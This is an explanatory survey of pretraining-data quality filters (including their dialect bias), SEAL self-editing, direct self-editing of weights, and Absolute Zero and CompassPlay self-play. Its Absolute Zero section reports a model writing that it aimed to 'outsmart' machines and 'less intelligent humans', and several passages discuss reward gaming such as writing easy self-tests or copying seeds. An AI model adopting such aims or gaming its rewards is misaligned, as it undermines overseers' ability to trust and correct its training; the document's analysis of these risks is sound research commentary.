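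FineWeb-Edu's scorer predicts a page's rating instead of whether the page belongs to a curated set, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. A German version still gives some support to the conclusion about bad text. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) had a Mistral model rate 1.4 million German pages from 0 to 5, then trained a scorer on the ratings, as in FineWeb-Edu. The scorer placed 53% of their corpus between 0 and 1. In tests that each used 20 billion training tokens, removing text that scored below 1 didn't help, removing text below 2 did, and raising the threshold to 3 brought no further gain. The text below 2 was often advertisements, social media logs or index pages.

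### What the filters remove

In English, the higher threshold also removes a good deal of ordinary writing. Penedo and colleagues grouped samples of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by topic and found that FineWeb-Edu has larger shares of education and history, and smaller shares of business, finance and law; entertainment; and travel and real estate.

They also used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, to measure how well models trained on each dataset predict different kinds of text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

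| Text | Perplexity, FineWeb | Perplexity, FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers (arXiv) | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia, mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Program code (GitHub) | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Wikipedia, arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets, White-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets, African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The FineWeb-Edu model predicts formal writing better than the unfiltered model does, and informal writing worse. Few developers would mind that it does worse on 4chan and several misogynist forums, but the results on tweets are more troubling. The unfiltered model's perplexity is already 2.5 times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and filtering raises the ratio to 3.0. The rubric doesn't mention dialect, but selecting for clear, school-like prose seems to be enough to widen the gap.

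*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) examines whose writing passes such a filter, and treats the selection of training text as an expression of beliefs about language. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that developers' values enter a model through their definition of a quality filter. FineWeb-Edu's developers wrote the definition and a language model interpreted it, so the values of both can affect the result.

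A document's style can also change the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision. Xu and colleagues report that rewording documents in the style of Wikipedia reverses the decision for about 7% of them. Some of these reversals may be correct by the rubric, which rewards coherent writing, but a page with useful information can still fall below the threshold because of how its author writes.

A developer can also have a model rewrite such pages instead of dropping them. Gold and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-8B rewrite German pages with scores between 1.5 and 2 as textbooks or blog posts. Training on the rewritten pages worked about as well as training on pages originally scored above 2. The rewritten text was shorter, and the researchers think it probably left out colloquial content, so rewriting may keep a page's information but lose its style.

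### English criteria in other languages

Most languages have too little curated text to train a quality filter, so researchers have tried to reuse English ones. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English. They scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original pages. They kept the top 10% of pages in each language.

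They checked for cultural bias by comparing the adapted FineWeb-Edu filter with the strongest existing multilingual one. On INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, small models trained separately in Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese averaged 36.0% with the adapted filter and 35.3% with the existing one. On CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.6% with the adapted filter and 61.4% with the existing one. The score was lower, at 59.3%, with a version of the filter trained only on English pages.

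Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that the adaptation adds no bias of its own if the English classifier is unbiased. The perplexities on tweets are a reason to doubt that it is. Comparing two quality filters also can't reveal a preference that both share. INCLUDE is a better check because the researchers also trained on unfiltered data, and the filtered models did slightly better on INCLUDE on average. The 8-billion-parameter model is a weak test in any case, because it had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens and the filters chose only the last 63 billion.

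Filters can transfer well between languages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a filter on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and applied it to French pages. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with that of a filter trained on French, and a model trained on the pages it selected had higher average accuracy than one trained on the French filter's selection. The researchers had hypothesised that quality means dense information and logical coherence in any language. But they could not tell whether the filter detects these or only formatting that its curated examples share, such as Wikipedia markup and the layout of instructions. If it detects only formatting, an informative page in an unfamiliar format would rank low in every language.

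### Better models at equal compute

Developers who use these filters can reply that training compute is limited, so including one page leaves less room for others, and that filtered data produce better models for the same amount of compute. In comparisons by Penedo and colleagues, filtered data did produce better models on average, but the gain varied widely across benchmarks.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes on 172 billion tokens from each of three web datasets, with and without filtering. They tested the original FineWeb-Edu classifier alongside their own method, which arranges similar passages in a tree of groups. Gemini rates up to 100 passages from a group. If the average rating is clearly high or low, the program keeps or drops the whole group, and otherwise it splits the group and repeats the process. The table gives the average relative change in each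 score compared with no filtering, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Subject | FineWeb-Edu classifier | Gemini, FineWeb-Edu rubric | Gemini, general rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | +11.0 | +14.0 | +10.3 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | +1.1 | +7.5 | +10.7 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday events | 0.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | −0.1 | +3.4 | +3.9 |
| WinoGrande | Resolving pronouns | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
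| PIQA | Practical tasks | −0.5 | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| SIQA | Social situations | −0.6 | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | −0.6 | +4.5 | +1.5 |

The classifier's average gain over the eight benchmarks is 1.3%, but slightly below zero without ARC. ARC tests school science, which is close to what Llama looks for under the rubric, so a large gain there is unsurprising. The fall on MMLU conflicts with the 2024 result, although Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that they used a different model and amount of training.

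The Gemini versions improved every benchmark, which suggests that the narrow gain is not inherent in rating pages with a language model. Both the rater and the method of extending its ratings were new, so it is hard to tell which change broadened the gain. The general rubric, which favors varied text that teaches language and common sense, did better than the educational rubric on six of the eight benchmarks. The educational rubric did better on ARC and MMLU, the two that Penedo and colleagues had highlighted.

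In the results of Sabolčec and colleagues, the gains were also concentrated in a few benchmarks. With their adapted FineWeb-Edu filter, a one-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 2.9 points over nine benchmarks. About three-quarters of the total gain came from ARC, its translated version and OpenBookQA.

Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their models only on academic benchmarks, without training them to follow instructions, and that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable. The choice of test can reverse the result, since a model trained on the unfiltered corpus predicts Reddit posts and tweets better than one trained on FineWeb-Edu.

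## A model that writes its own fine-tuning data and settings: SEAL

Quality filters choose among existing texts, but a model can also rewrite a text before training on it, as a student turns a lecture into notes. One reason to try this is that fine-tuning on a short passage teaches a model little. When Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, answered questions about passages it could not see, fine-tuning on the relevant passage raised its accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. SEAL, a method from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), trains a model to write more useful material for its own fine-tuning. In one experiment, the model also chooses the training settings.

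### Two nested loops

SEAL needs a context, such as a passage, and a test with known answers, such as questions about the passage. After reading the context, the model writes a self-edit, a piece of text that determines how its weights will change. A self-edit may contain training examples, hyperparameters or both. One round of training has five steps:

1. The model reads each context and writes several self-edits.
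2. For each self-edit, a program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model.
3. Each copy takes the test.
4. The program keeps the self-edits that raised the score and discards the copies.
5. The model trains on the self-edits that the program kept, which makes it more likely to write similar ones in the next round.

Most of what the copies learned disappears with them. The lasting change is that the model writes better self-edits.

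The second step happens hundreds of times in a round, so it has to be cheap. SEAL uses LoRA, in which two small added matrices, B and A, modify each original weight matrix W:

new matrix = W + (α/r) × B × A

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, then B has 4,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,000 columns. The rank r is small, and α sets the strength of the change. In the experiment with passages, r was 32 and α was 64. At that rank, B and A together contain 256,000 weights, or 1.6% of the 16 million in W. Gradient steps change only B and A, so discarding a copy means deleting these two matrices.

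The reward for a self-edit is 1 if the model does better on the test after training on it, and 0 otherwise. The program can't calculate how this reward would change with the model's weights, because a whole fine-tuning run and a set of sampled answers lie in between. Zweiger and colleagues therefore treat the reward as a fixed number, which gives the update

direction of update = average of [reward × gradient of ln p(self-edit given context)]

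where p is the probability that the model gives to its own self-edit. A self-edit with a reward of 0 drops out of the average. The rest is the gradient of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the self-edits that helped. This method, called ReST^EM, is a form of filtered imitation, in which the model samples many outputs and then imitates the successful ones.

The researchers also tried GRPO and PPO but found the training unstable, possibly because those methods also push the model away from outputs with low rewards, and the reward here is noisy. A self-edit that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one, so each round tests new self-edits on the current weights.

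### Learning facts from passages

The larger experiment used SQuAD, a set of short passages with questions and reference answers. The model was prompted to list implications of the passage, and each copy trained on the passage and this list. The copy then answered the questions without seeing the passage.

In each of two rounds, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the program kept only the best one for each passage. The binary reward would instead accept every self-edit that raised the model's score. Suppose the model scores 40% on a passage's questions before fine-tuning, and its five self-edits lead to scores of 33%, 40%, 47%, 53% and 60%. The binary rule would reward the last three, but the program would keep only the last. Since every round ended with 50 self-edits for 50 passages, a passage must have supplied one even if none of its five helped.

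The final test used 200 other passages with 974 questions, and GPT-4.1 checked the model's answers against the reference answers. In the "one passage" column, the model trains on each passage separately. In the other column, it trains on all 200 in a single run.

| Training data | Correct, one passage (%) | Correct, 200 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
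| Passage and untrained self-edits | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL beat GPT-4.1 on single passages by about seven questions out of 974, so the two are roughly equal, which is still a good result for a 7-billion-parameter model. The training added 7.3 points to the score on single passages but only 2.8 points in the run with 200 passages. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that scores are lower in the larger run because updates from different passages interfere with one another.

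A change of prompt had a larger effect than the training. The researchers repeated the single-passage experiment with four other prompts:

| What the prompt asks for | Before training (%) | After two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A list of implications | 39.7 | 47.0 |
| A long list of implications | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| The passage rewritten in a few ways | 49.4 | 55.6 |
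| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 48.7 |

Asking for a "long" list raised the score by 9.6 points without reinforcement learning. In an example from the paper, training also made the self-edits longer and more detailed, so part of SEAL's gain may come from writing more. Training still helped with every prompt. The paper reports a gain of roughly 6 to 11 points in all cases, but the gain for the long list was only 2.5 points. GPT-4.1 received only the plain request for implications, and a better prompt might have improved its data too.

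This experiment checks the model's judgement against reference answers to about five questions per test passage. A self-edit may contain many more statements than that, and a false one lowers the score only if it affects the answer to one of the questions. The researchers, rather than the model, searched for the training settings and chose a learning rate of 0.001 and ten passes over the data.

### Choosing settings for puzzles

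The model did choose settings in the other experiment, which used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles unrelated to the school science test also called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their correct output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The self-edit for a puzzle is a short list of settings. Four of them turn on or off different kinds of data augmentation, which add altered versions of the examples, such as rotated, flipped or resized grids. The model also chooses whether the loss covers all tokens or only output tokens, the learning rate, and the number of passes over the data. A program then fine-tunes a copy of the model with these settings. Unlike agents that tune settings over many runs, the model chooses them without seeing the results of earlier trials on the same puzzle.

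Zweiger and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The model wrote 15 self-edits for each of 11 training puzzles and trained on those that led to the correct grid, leaving out any that needed more than 375 training steps. It then wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles. Of these self-edits, 72.5% led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the training. The model solved none of the puzzles without fine-tuning, and all of them with a configuration that people had designed.

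These percentages come from only 40 trials, five self-edits for each of eight puzzles. SEAL succeeded in 29 of them and the untrained model in 8. Each puzzle accounts for 12.5 percentage points. The researchers also chose the puzzles because this model could solve them with good settings, so the 100% for the hand-made configuration follows from that selection. We can infer little from the result about how SEAL would do on the full set of puzzles.

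The model also may or may not have learned to fit the settings to each puzzle. One fixed configuration, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and two passes, solved all eight puzzles, so the model may simply have learned a good default. The training round tested 165 configurations, and an ordinary search with the same number of trials might have found an equally good one. Comparing SEAL with such a search would show whether the language model contributes anything beyond the trials.

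### The cost of the reward

To score one self-edit, the program has to fine-tune a model and test it, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Each round of the passage experiment had 250 self-edits, and the program tested each one three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. The 750 runs took about six hours on two H100 GPUs. In contrast, when a maths problem has a fixed answer, a simple text comparison can score a model's response almost instantly.

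Most of this computation goes into training the model to write self-edits. Once the model has learned, it only has to write a self-edit for each new passage and fine-tune on it, with no test.

Some later methods reward a model in a similar way for writing problems. *GASP* (2026), a paper on self-play for coding, describes one called SOAR, in which a teacher model writes practice questions for a student model. The teacher's reward is the student's measured improvement on a set of hard, real mathematics problems. *GASP* notes that this reward requires repeated training runs and can be sparse or noisy when the real problems are extremely hard.

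*CompassPlay* (2026) avoids those runs by comparing gradients. A small gradient step on a new problem changes the loss on a set of reference problems by approximately

change in reference loss ≈ −learning rate × (gradient on new problem · gradient on reference problems)

The dot means that the program multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the products. If the sum is positive, training on the new problem should also help with the reference problems. The approximation holds only for small steps, so it might be inaccurate for SEAL's ten passes over a self-edit. The method also still needs an answer key for its reference problems.

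### Giving the model more freedom

SEAL's prompts tell the model what kind of text to write. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, let the model write this instruction itself and choose the learning rate and other settings with it. In one version, the model also saw a record of the two best and two worst instructions so far. For comparison, the researchers ran two of SEAL's own prompts, which makes the study a partial replication. The table gives the share of correct answers on 200 passages, with a margin of error of about three points:

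| Instruction | Before training (%) | Best round (%) | After four rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL's list of implications | 20.3 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| SEAL's rewriting prompt | 50.3 | 50.3 | 40.7 |
| Written by the model | 26.3 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Written by the model, with a record | 4.4 | 45.1 | 36.5 |

With the list of implications, training added 7.1 points, close to the 7.3 in the original experiment, although it took twice as many rounds. With the rewriting prompt, training took away 9.6 points, whereas it had added 6.2 in the original.

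The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Cheong and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and kept two self-edits per passage instead of one. They also fine-tuned the copies only on the model's own text, without the passage. They suspect the passage stabilised SEAL's training, in which case repeated exposure to it would explain part of SEAL's score. Exposure alone can't explain much, since training on just the passage added less than a point. The rewrites also became shorter as accuracy fell. Cheong and colleagues suggest the selection favoured short, safe rewrites and gradually taught the model to leave facts out.

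The score of 4.4% shows how badly a poor choice of settings can hurt results. For that test the model had picked a learning rate of 0.0015 and 15 passes, and two of its instructions in the same training round used 0.005. Cheong and colleagues attribute the collapse to these learning rates. But the instruction for that test also asked for hypothetical scenarios and alternative explanations, which are poor material for factual questions, so the learning rate may not be the only cause. The mistake was easy to detect, since the failed instructions entered the record as the worst two. The score recovered in the next round.

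The five instructions the model proposed in each round also became more alike, a slower problem that was harder to correct. With the record, their average similarity in wording rose from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means identical, and by the fourth round all five had the same settings. Without the record, the instructions settled on metaphors, such as comparing a concept to a gear in a machine, along with conditional statements and paradoxes. Filtered imitation encourages this because an instruction that does slightly better on many passages supplies most of the examples for the next training step, and the model then proposes little else. None of the model's own instructions displaced the two from SEAL that the researchers had put at the top of the record.

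### Forgetting under successive edits

A model that updates itself regularly has to keep what it learned from earlier updates. Fine-tuning on new material can overwrite older knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To measure it, Zweiger and colleagues updated SEAL on a series of passages, using one self-edit for each, and retested it on all the earlier passages after every update. Accuracy on those passages declined gradually as the updates accumulated, though the model did not collapse completely.

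SEAL's reward does not prevent this, because it depends only on the questions about the current passage. A self-edit that gains one correct answer there but loses ten elsewhere still receives a reward of 1. Zweiger and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for lower scores on earlier tasks, which would make each reward take even more computation.

*STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that evaluates each self-edit. The gate rejects or scales down edits that would cause too much forgetting, but it can protect only the abilities it measures.

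Another approach is to mix older material into each update. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes forgetting to drift away from the pretraining data, and finds that training on some of that data alongside the new task greatly reduces forgetting. Text the model generates works well as a substitute, provided the model is large enough for both the old and the new knowledge. SEAL could add such text to every self-edit, although this would presumably preserve the model's existing mistakes along with its knowledge. Most of the paper's experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and a single new task, so it isn't certain that the method would work over a long series of updates to a model of SEAL's size.

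### Questions that the model writes itself

SEAL can train only on passages that come with questions and answers, and most text has none. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could also write the questions while the passage is still in its context. This is promising because a model can answer questions much more easily with the passage in context than from memory, and the researchers chose SQuAD because Qwen2.5-7B can understand the dataset's passages when they are in context. The answers would come from the passage, whereas systems that train without known answers, such as R-Zero, depend on agreement between the model's own attempts.

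A misreading could still go undetected. Suppose a passage gives 1883 as the year work on a bridge began and 1890 as the year it opened, and the model confuses the two. It then writes 1883 as the opening year in both its self-edit and its answer key. Fine-tuning on the self-edit raises the score, so SEAL rewards the model for training itself on the wrong date. Facts that the model overlooks would be missing from both the self-edit and the questions, so the score wouldn't reveal the omission either.

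Training could also distort the questions. If the reward depends on questions that the model writes, the model can increase its reward by asking only what its self-edit answers word for word. *CompassPlay* found a related problem when the prompt for its problem-writer included the seed problem behind the reference set. The problem-writer learned to copy the seed, and the researchers had to add a novelty factor to suppress this. For SEAL, a fixed copy of the model could write the questions before the self-edit exists, which would remove the incentive to write easy questions but wouldn't prevent misreadings.

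The proposal also conflicts somewhat with the paper's criticism of other methods. Zweiger and colleagues argue that methods in which a model supplies its own reward are fundamentally limited by the model's current ability to evaluate, and that learning from external data is more powerful. With self-written questions, the passage would still come from an external source, but the model would write the test itself. To measure any loss in accuracy, researchers could train SEAL on SQuAD with self-written questions, test it on the original ones, and compare the result with the 47.0% it reached with a proper answer key.

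### Editing weights directly

In SEAL, the model controls the fine-tuning data and sometimes the settings, but gradient descent determines the new weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November 2026 preprint, Fan, He and colleagues removed gradient descent. They gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights in a Python session, along with its graded answers to practice math problems. The model could run code on the weights and test an edited version of itself, with a limit of 20 such runs per session.

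In one session, the starting report showed that 80.5% of the model's answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and found a direction u that separated them. It then weakened this direction slightly in two weight matrices:

new matrix = W − 0.05 × u × (uᵀW)

Here u is a single column of numbers and uᵀW is a single row, so the change has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA update. The model calculated this change with a short program instead of learning it by gradient steps. The edit raised accuracy on 490 held-out problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

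In a later set of eight sessions, the researchers' program tested each edit on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted three edits and withdrew in the other five sessions. The best edit added 0.5 to one group of parameters in every layer of a certain type, which raised accuracy to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains do not build on one another, although Fan and colleagues write that the model "only gets better" over these sessions. Among the smaller models, the 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and the 9-billion-parameter version submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

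Both methods use questions with known answers to judge a change. SEAL's fine-tuning adds facts the model didn't have, while the direct edits mainly help it finish answers it could already work out. This difference matters when interpreting the gains, because even a random change can sometimes stop a model from repeating itself.

*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which failed to finish about 90% of its answers. A program applied each edit the model proposed and kept it if the model then solved more practice questions. On GSM8K, the best self-edited model in one set of runs scored 31.9%, up from about 12%, and the best model from a random search scored 32.8%. On MATH500, which has harder problems, the model reached 17.3% with its own edits, while random search with the same number of trials found no improvement. Listing the weights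 differently led to much higher scores, up to 62.2% on GSM8K, but the researchers have not run random search under those conditions.

The small model could apparently explain little about why its edits worked. One explanation was, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11", which it had copied from an answer to a practice question. The 27-billion-parameter model chose its edits much more systematically, by measuring its own activity and testing the results. Its best edit was still a uniform shift to one kind of parameter, which a random search might also find. Ling and colleagues recommend comparing any such result with random search under the same conditions.

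## A model that sets itself coding problems: Absolute Zero

SEAL needs passages and questions from people, and reinforcement learning with a verifier normally needs problems with known answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model without either. The model writes small Python programs as problems, a Python interpreter runs them to find the true answers, and the same model tries to work out those answers without running the code. The trained system is called the Absolute Zero Reasoner.

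### One round of self-play

Every task is built from a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. Take a program that drops the even numbers from a list and adds up the others:

| Task type | The solver sees | The solver must find | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [1, 2, 3, 5] | The output | 9 |
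| Abduction | The program and the output 9 | An input | [1, 2, 3, 5], [9] or any other list that gives 9 |
| Induction | [1, 2, 3, 5] → 9, [4, 6] → 0, [7, 2] → 7 and a short message | The program | Any program that is also right on hidden inputs |

The hidden inputs catch programs that fit the visible examples by accident. A program that adds up the odd numbers but ignores repeats passes all three examples above but fails on [3, 3], where the output should be 6. Each real induction task has ten inputs, and the solver gets five of them.

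A round of training goes as follows:

1. As proposer, the model sees six earlier tasks and writes a program and an input that differ from them. For an induction task, it receives an earlier program and writes ten inputs and a message.
2. The interpreter runs the program. The program must finish without an error, return something, avoid certain modules (such as those for random numbers and dates), and give the same output twice. That output becomes the answer key.
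3. The model makes eight attempts at the task, and the pass rate determines the proposer's reward.
4. As solver, the model answers a batch of tasks. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −0.5, and a badly formatted one −1.
5. A training update changes the shared weights using the rewards from both roles.

The model's first proposals start from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues note that the model could have started without this program.

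The update resembles GRPO, but it compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type instead of the average for the same problem. A correct answer to a task that the model always solves therefore still gets a positive advantage. Every valid task joins the pool of earlier tasks, even if the proposer got no reward for it. So the proposer's reward affects what the model learns to propose, but it doesn't filter the training data.

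### Correct answers to pointless questions

The interpreter makes the proposer's misunderstandings mostly harmless. If the proposer writes a program to add up the primes below 20 and wrongly includes 1, the solver still only has to predict what the program returns, which is 78. A solver that answers 78 has read the code properly.

A task can have a correct answer key and still not be worth practising. Zhao and colleagues found that some programs contained global variables that revealed the answer. Removing these variables automatically lowered performance on the self-play tasks, so they kept the variables. They suggest that the solver still does some useful reasoning when the answer is visible. In another experiment, they asked the model to write new programs that built on earlier ones. It often wrote a program that just returned the earlier program's result, so the new task was no harder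 than the old one.

Induction tasks also leave the proposer's message unchecked. The message might describe adding up the even numbers when the program adds up the odd ones. The solver would then have to detect that the examples contradict the message.

### The reward for difficulty

If the solver's measured pass rate on a task is p, the proposer's reward is

reward = 0 if p = 0 or p = 1, and 1 − p otherwise

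A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns a reward of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, while one it gets right four times earns 0.5 and one it gets right seven times earns 0.125. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. Filters based on p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, instead give the highest score to tasks solved half the time.

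As the solver improves at a kind of task, its pass rate rises and the proposer's reward for that kind of task falls. This pushes the proposer towards tasks the solver hasn't mastered. The proposer gets no reward for impossible tasks.

With only eight attempts, though, luck matters. A very hard task often fails all eight and earns nothing. If the true pass rate is p, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the average reward is

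average reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

| True pass rate | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.53 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 87.5% | 0.13 |

Reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With sixteen attempts, it would be highest at about 17%, so the number of attempts is itself a setting that controls difficulty.

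A task that the solver can only guess can also earn the proposer the same reward as one that is hard to reason through. Suppose a program scrambles its input thoroughly and returns a number from 1 to 8. Guessing succeeds about one time in eight, so the proposer earns a good reward, and the solver may never improve. The list of forbidden modules includes Python's standard tools for scrambling data, but a model could write out the arithmetic itself. Zhao and colleagues do not report that this happened. They found that the proposer's programs tended to be somewhat more convoluted than the solver's for the same function.

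Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested a reward of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which peaks when the pass rate p is one half. It lowered final validation accuracy by 2%. They also collected 800 deduction tasks from different stages of a run with the original reward and found that the later tasks were harder, so the proposer responds to the incentive.

While planning a new task during training, a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment", report several concerning passages from the same model, and conclude that self-play still needs oversight. The prompt had asked for a difficult puzzle for a "test subject", and the reward is highest when the solver usually fails, so the model may only have been restating its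 assignment in a grandiose way. The example doesn't show harmful behaviour, but it does show that strange reasoning can appear in the proposer's role, where checking the solver's final answers wouldn't reveal it.

### Benchmark results

The main experiments started from two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B and a version specialised for code. Zhao and colleagues compared the results with models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on curated problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo used mostly mathematics, and AceCoder used programming. The overall score is the mean of the averages on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks:

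| Starting model | Further training | Coding (%) | Maths (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo, 8,500 problems | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 57,000 problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AceCoder, 22,000 problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
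| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

When both methods started from Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero beat Absolute Zero by 1.8 points, almost entirely because it did better at mathematics. The best Absolute Zero model beat Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model, by 1.8 points, but it started from a different model. The first comparison is fairer, and in it training on self-written coding tasks came close to training on a large set of curated problems, which is still impressive for a method that uses none.

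The gains in mathematics, 10.9 points for the general model and 15.2 for the coding model, are surprising because the models practised only on programs. Training on curated coding problems raised mathematics scores by an average of only 0.65 points. Some of the gain may come from the contamination that Lambert suspects in the Qwen models. Llama-3.1-8B's overall score rose only from 16.0% to 19.2%, while SimpleRL-Zoo's training raised it to 20.5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a weaker starting model. Consistent with this, larger models in the Qwen coding family gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. A run with random rewards would help separate these explanations.

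Training the proposer seems to help only a little. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the model still wrote its own tasks but was trained only on the solver's rewards. It scored 45.4% overall, compared with 46.8% for the full method, so four-fifths of the gain over the starting model came without any reward for difficulty. The score fell more when the six example tasks were dropped from the proposer's prompt (to 43.8%) or when induction tasks were left out. Variety seems to matter at least as much as difficulty, although differences of one or two points between single runs are weak evidence.

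### New abilities or more reliable old ones

A higher score can mean that a model solves problems that were previously beyond it, or that it solves more reliably what it could already solve now and then. Chae and colleagues tried to separate these with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem with pass rate p, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@64 of 96%. If training raises the pass rate to 50%, pass@1 improves tenfold, while pass@64 rises only to nearly 100%. Pass@k with a large k therefore shows roughly which problems a model can solve at least occasionally.

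Chae and colleagues compared Absolute Zero models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with their starting models on coding and competition mathematics. The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the starting models did better when given many, though this second difference was not statistically significant. Self-play seems to have made correct answers more frequent without enabling the models to solve new problems. Training also made the models' outputs less varied. In the 3-billion-parameter model, variety fell more slowly when the proposer was not trained.

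Chae and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that Absolute Zero is bounded by the starting model's reasoning capacity. They reason that training can only reward answers the model samples, so an answer with a probability of zero is never rewarded and stays at zero.

This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. The strict version rules out almost nothing, because language models normally give every sequence of tokens some probability above zero. A second version limits how much the total probability of very unlikely answers can grow in one update, but small increases compound. Growth of 5% per step would multiply a probability by about 17,000 over 200 steps. The argument also treats each problem separately, while real training changes weights that all problems share, so practice on one task can make an unsampled answer to another more likely. The measurements are better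 evidence than the theorem, but they cover one method and two fairly small models.

### Choosing tasks by their gradient: CompassPlay

In Absolute Zero, two tasks with the same pass rate earn the same reward, even if one teaches a useful skill and the other only requires long arithmetic. *CompassPlay*, from September 2026, replaces this difficulty reward with one that compares gradients to estimate how much a task would help on a set of reference problems.

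The reward is the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

reward = (gradient on new task · gradient on reference problems) ÷ (length of first gradient × length of second)

Dividing by the lengths means that only the direction counts. In a model with just two weights, suppose the reference gradient is (1, 0). A task with gradient (3, 4) has a product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6. A task with gradient (0.9, 0.1) has a product of 0.9 but a cosine of 0.99, because it points in almost the same direction as the reference. The undivided product would favour the first task because its gradient is longer. In a comparison with one run each, the cosine led to higher average accuracy late in training, by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on mathematics.

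Only tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails can earn this reward. The reference set consists of 32 problems with worked solutions from the training part of the MATH benchmark. The proposer never sees them, and the solver doesn't train on them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for 200 steps with each method, using three random seeds for *CompassPlay* and Absolute Zero and one for the version that trains only the solver. The scores are averages over the last quarter of training, with the standard deviation between seeds:

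| Method | Coding (%) | Maths (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
| Only the solver trained | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| Absolute Zero | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 | 71 |
| *CompassPlay* | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 | 95 |

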